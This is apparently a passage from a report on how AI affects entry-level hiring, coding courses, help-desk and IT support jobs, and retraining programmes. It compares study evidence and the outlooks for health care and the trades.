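AI's effect on entry-level jobs is hard to measure because other changes also affected hiring around the time ChatGPT came out. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates discourage companies from expanding. Many companies had also hired far more people than usual during the pandemic and later cut back. Irwin and Brown report that the Burning Glass researchers name both as possible causes of the missing jobs. The researchers' trend line can't separate these causes from AI, because it shows only that employment is lower than it would have been if past growth had continued.

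Remote work is another possible explanation for the rise in unemployment among young graduates, since beginners are harder to train from a distance. McKinsey cites New York Fed economists who estimate that it accounts for much of the rise.

Some of the decline may also have started before chatbots. CareerForce, Minnesota's public employment service, cites figures from the investment firm SignalFire showing that the largest technology companies' hiring of new graduates has fallen by more than 50% since 2019. Because the figures start three years before ChatGPT's release, they don't show how much of the fall came afterwards.

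The payroll study deals with these explanations better than the trend line does, because it compares workers within the same company. Suppose an insurer employs 100 young people in exposed jobs and 100 in less exposed ones. Higher interest rates lead it to cut both groups to 90. If the exposed group instead falls to 75, rates explain the drop to 90, and something else explains the remaining gap of about 17%:

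1 − 75/90 ≈ 0.17

The decline in young workers' employment may have causes other than AI. For example, an insurer that hired too many junior programmers in 2021, but no extra maintenance staff, might later cut back only on programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without technology firms, where over-hiring was a particular concern, and without jobs that people can do remotely. The decline remained in both cases. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline, which is also evidence against a general slump in those occupations, though companies that need to save money often stop hiring beginners first.

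Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini compared companies that adopted generative AI with companies that didn't. Junior employment fell sharply at the companies that adopted it, while senior employment hardly changed. But companies choose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

These checks make it likely that AI has reduced hiring of beginners in the most exposed occupations, but they don't show how much of the 19% gap it caused. The evidence that AI has reduced white-collar employment overall is much weaker. McKinsey notes that Yale's Budget Lab has found no clear economy-wide effect of AI. This is compatible with the payroll study, because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce.

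The reason companies aren't hiring junior programmers matters to someone deciding what to study. If it is mainly high interest rates, the jobs should return when rates fall, and she could study in the meantime. If it is mainly AI, the jobs may never return, and improvements in AI would probably remove more of them while she studied.

### Coding courses and help desks

For about a decade, free coding courses were one of the most popular routes to well-paid jobs for people without degrees. Launchpad Philly, a nonprofit programme in Philadelphia, opened in 2022 to help high school students and recent graduates learn to code, build a portfolio, get mentoring and find a job. Redelmeier (2026) reports in *AI's decimation of entry level tech jobs forces learn-to-code programs to adapt* that the job market changed before the first group finished training. Most of Launchpad's participants come from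 public schools and have no degree, and even computer science graduates now struggle to find work.

The programme is rewriting its curriculum to include AI skills and project management, and is offering more direct work experience. Its executive director, Dannyelle Austin, described realising that "we don't know what the jobs are, what the skills are" that get people hired.

Someone learning Python from a chatbot can also end up training for a job that local companies aren't hiring for, and she has no staff to notice the problem. Recruiters do seem to like AI skills on a CV, but for many of the workers whom Oduro and Akanegbu describe, training in those skills led only to unsteady, low-paid work. In their brief, which draws on Akanegbu's research with Black workers in Atlanta, they argue that training is most valuable alongside efforts to improve people's living and working conditions.

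The shop worker's choice of IT support looks riskier too. In *Redesigning Early-Career Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (2026), the training nonprofit NPower and the Burning Glass Institute rated 52 entry-level technology jobs by how much of the work AI could do. Help-desk associate was among the most exposed, along with data analyst, business analyst and clinical data entry operator. Field service technician, installer, desktop engineer and cybersecurity analyst were among the least exposed.

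These ratings are judgments about which tasks AI could do, not measures of job losses. The cybersecurity rating is the least convincing, because most of that work happens on a screen. The others make sense, since a technician has to be in a customer's office to replace a failed part.

NPower also held four meetings in November 2025 with employers, who said they weren't yet replacing junior workers with AI. But they were unsure which jobs it would change, so they were choosing experienced staff and contractors. They also had fewer middle managers to train beginners. Many wanted two or three years' experience even for early-career jobs. One cybersecurity executive said that AI had taken "all the easy things that would have helped entry-level talent".

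Entry-level jobs train people as well as getting work done, as Stanford Social Innovation Review points out. A company that gives its simple support tickets to AI saves money immediately, but the resulting shortage of experienced technicians comes years later and also affects its competitors. Each company therefore has an incentive to leave the training to others, which is a problem tutoring cannot solve.

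NPower's answer is to change what it teaches and to replace internships with apprenticeships, final projects and simulations of real work. Employers at its meetings said projects and portfolios could stand in for years of experience. A self-taught learner could build a portfolio at home, although employers may wonder how much of it a chatbot made. NPower argues that the shortage of beginner jobs is permanent rather than part of a normal downturn. It may be right, but it is asking funders to support its training programmes, and its job ratings and employer meetings can't show how long the shortage will last.

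### What public retraining was worth

Many adults who retrain have already lost a job that software can partly do. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied people who trained under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act or the law it replaced. The main training programme gives priority to people on public benefits and low incomes. Training ranged from nursing degrees to courses in Microsoft Office or Python. The researchers could use 108,215 of the roughly 1.6 million periods of training between 2012 and 2023.

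The researchers matched each trainee with someone who had only received help looking for a job. They required both people to have left the scheme in the same year and come from the same broad occupation, with similar exposure to AI, and matched them as closely as possible on age, education, location and other characteristics. The table gives the difference in earnings over the nine months after the scheme, in 2010 dollars.

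| Trainees | Extra earnings per quarter |
|---|---|
| Came from less AI-exposed jobs | About $1,960 |
| Came from more AI-exposed jobs | About $1,470 |
| Aimed for more AI-exposed jobs | About $1,040 |

The gain for people from exposed jobs was about 14% of earnings, which is large for public training programmes, as these often do little for pay in the short term.

Hyman and colleagues found that trainees who aimed for AI-exposed jobs gained 29% less than the average for people who had left such jobs. They describe this as a penalty for acquiring AI skills, but their measure of exposure scores how well machines could do an occupation's tasks. The most exposed occupations included customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks. The result is therefore better evidence about retraining for routine office work than about learning to use AI.

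Jobs exposed to AI can still be worth training for, since even these trainees gained about $4,200 a year. Hyman and colleagues estimate that in 25% to 40% of occupations, the average trainee moved into work that was both better paid and more exposed to AI. Former paralegals and other legal workers did especially well on this measure.

Caseworkers decided who could train, so assignment wasn't random, and they may have chosen the people most likely to succeed. It is reassuring that trainees and their matches had similar earnings before training, even though the researchers hadn't matched them on earnings. The main analysis covers only people who were employed throughout the quarters studied, but including the others gave almost the same result.

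The bigger doubt is whether the gains would be as large today. They came mostly from the latest years in the data, when employers were short of workers and, Hyman and colleagues suggest, more willing to consider someone with a training certificate. The data end in 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. Employers now hire more slowly, so someone who finished the same course in 2026 might gain much less. The trainees also had a course, a caseworker and help finding a job, none of which comes with a chatbot.

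### Health care and the trades

Demand for beginners has held up better in work that involves patients or physical repairs. Health care and social assistance was one of the two sectors that led US job growth in November, according to EconoTimes' *Revelio Labs Estimates U.S. Nonfarm Employment Rose by 37,600 Jobs in November* (2026). Revelio Labs' *White Collar Workers Are Getting the Blues* found that, as of early 2025, advertised white-collar pay had been flat since mid-2024, with early-career jobs doing worst, while blue-collar pay had kept rising.

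Forecasts for the next decade also favour these fields. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect much of the growth in better-paid jobs to come from health care, construction and management, and most of the decline in low-paid work to come from office support, retail and transport. The shop worker's present job may therefore also be at risk. By contrast, Indeed Hiring Lab expects AI to affect high-wage office work almost exclusively. The forecasts differ partly because McKinsey's also covers automation that doesn't use AI. Neither is precise enough to guide the choice of a particular course.

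Growing fields are not always a good choice. Health aides need little formal training and usually earn little, so growth there doesn't add many skilled jobs. Better-paid jobs are harder to enter. Nurses and electricians, for example, need a licence. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certification, and that only one in seven workers who need to leave a declining occupation could move to a growing one with little or no retraining.

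A chatbot can teach much less of this work than it can of programming:

| Job | What a chatbot can teach | What it can't provide | Outlook for beginners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior programmer | Nearly all the theory and most of the practice | Experience on a team | Adverts down 27% in four years |
| Help-desk technician | Most of the theory and some fault-finding | Real users and a company network | Highly exposed to AI |
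| Field service technician | Networking, electronics and fault-finding steps | Equipment and customers' sites | Among the least exposed |
| Electrician | Algebra, circuit theory and the electrical code | Years of supervised work | Growth expected in construction |
| Registered nurse | Anatomy, drug names and exam practice | Patients and clinical supervision | Rising employment in health care |

The jobs that are easiest to learn at home have the worst outlook. For other jobs, a chatbot can help people get into a course or apprenticeship and keep up with it, but an employer or college has to provide most of the training.

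The shop worker doesn't have to abandon the A+. It also covers the hardware skills that field service technicians use, so she could apply for those jobs as well as help-desk ones. Many field service jobs involve driving to customers all day, though, so she may need a car first.
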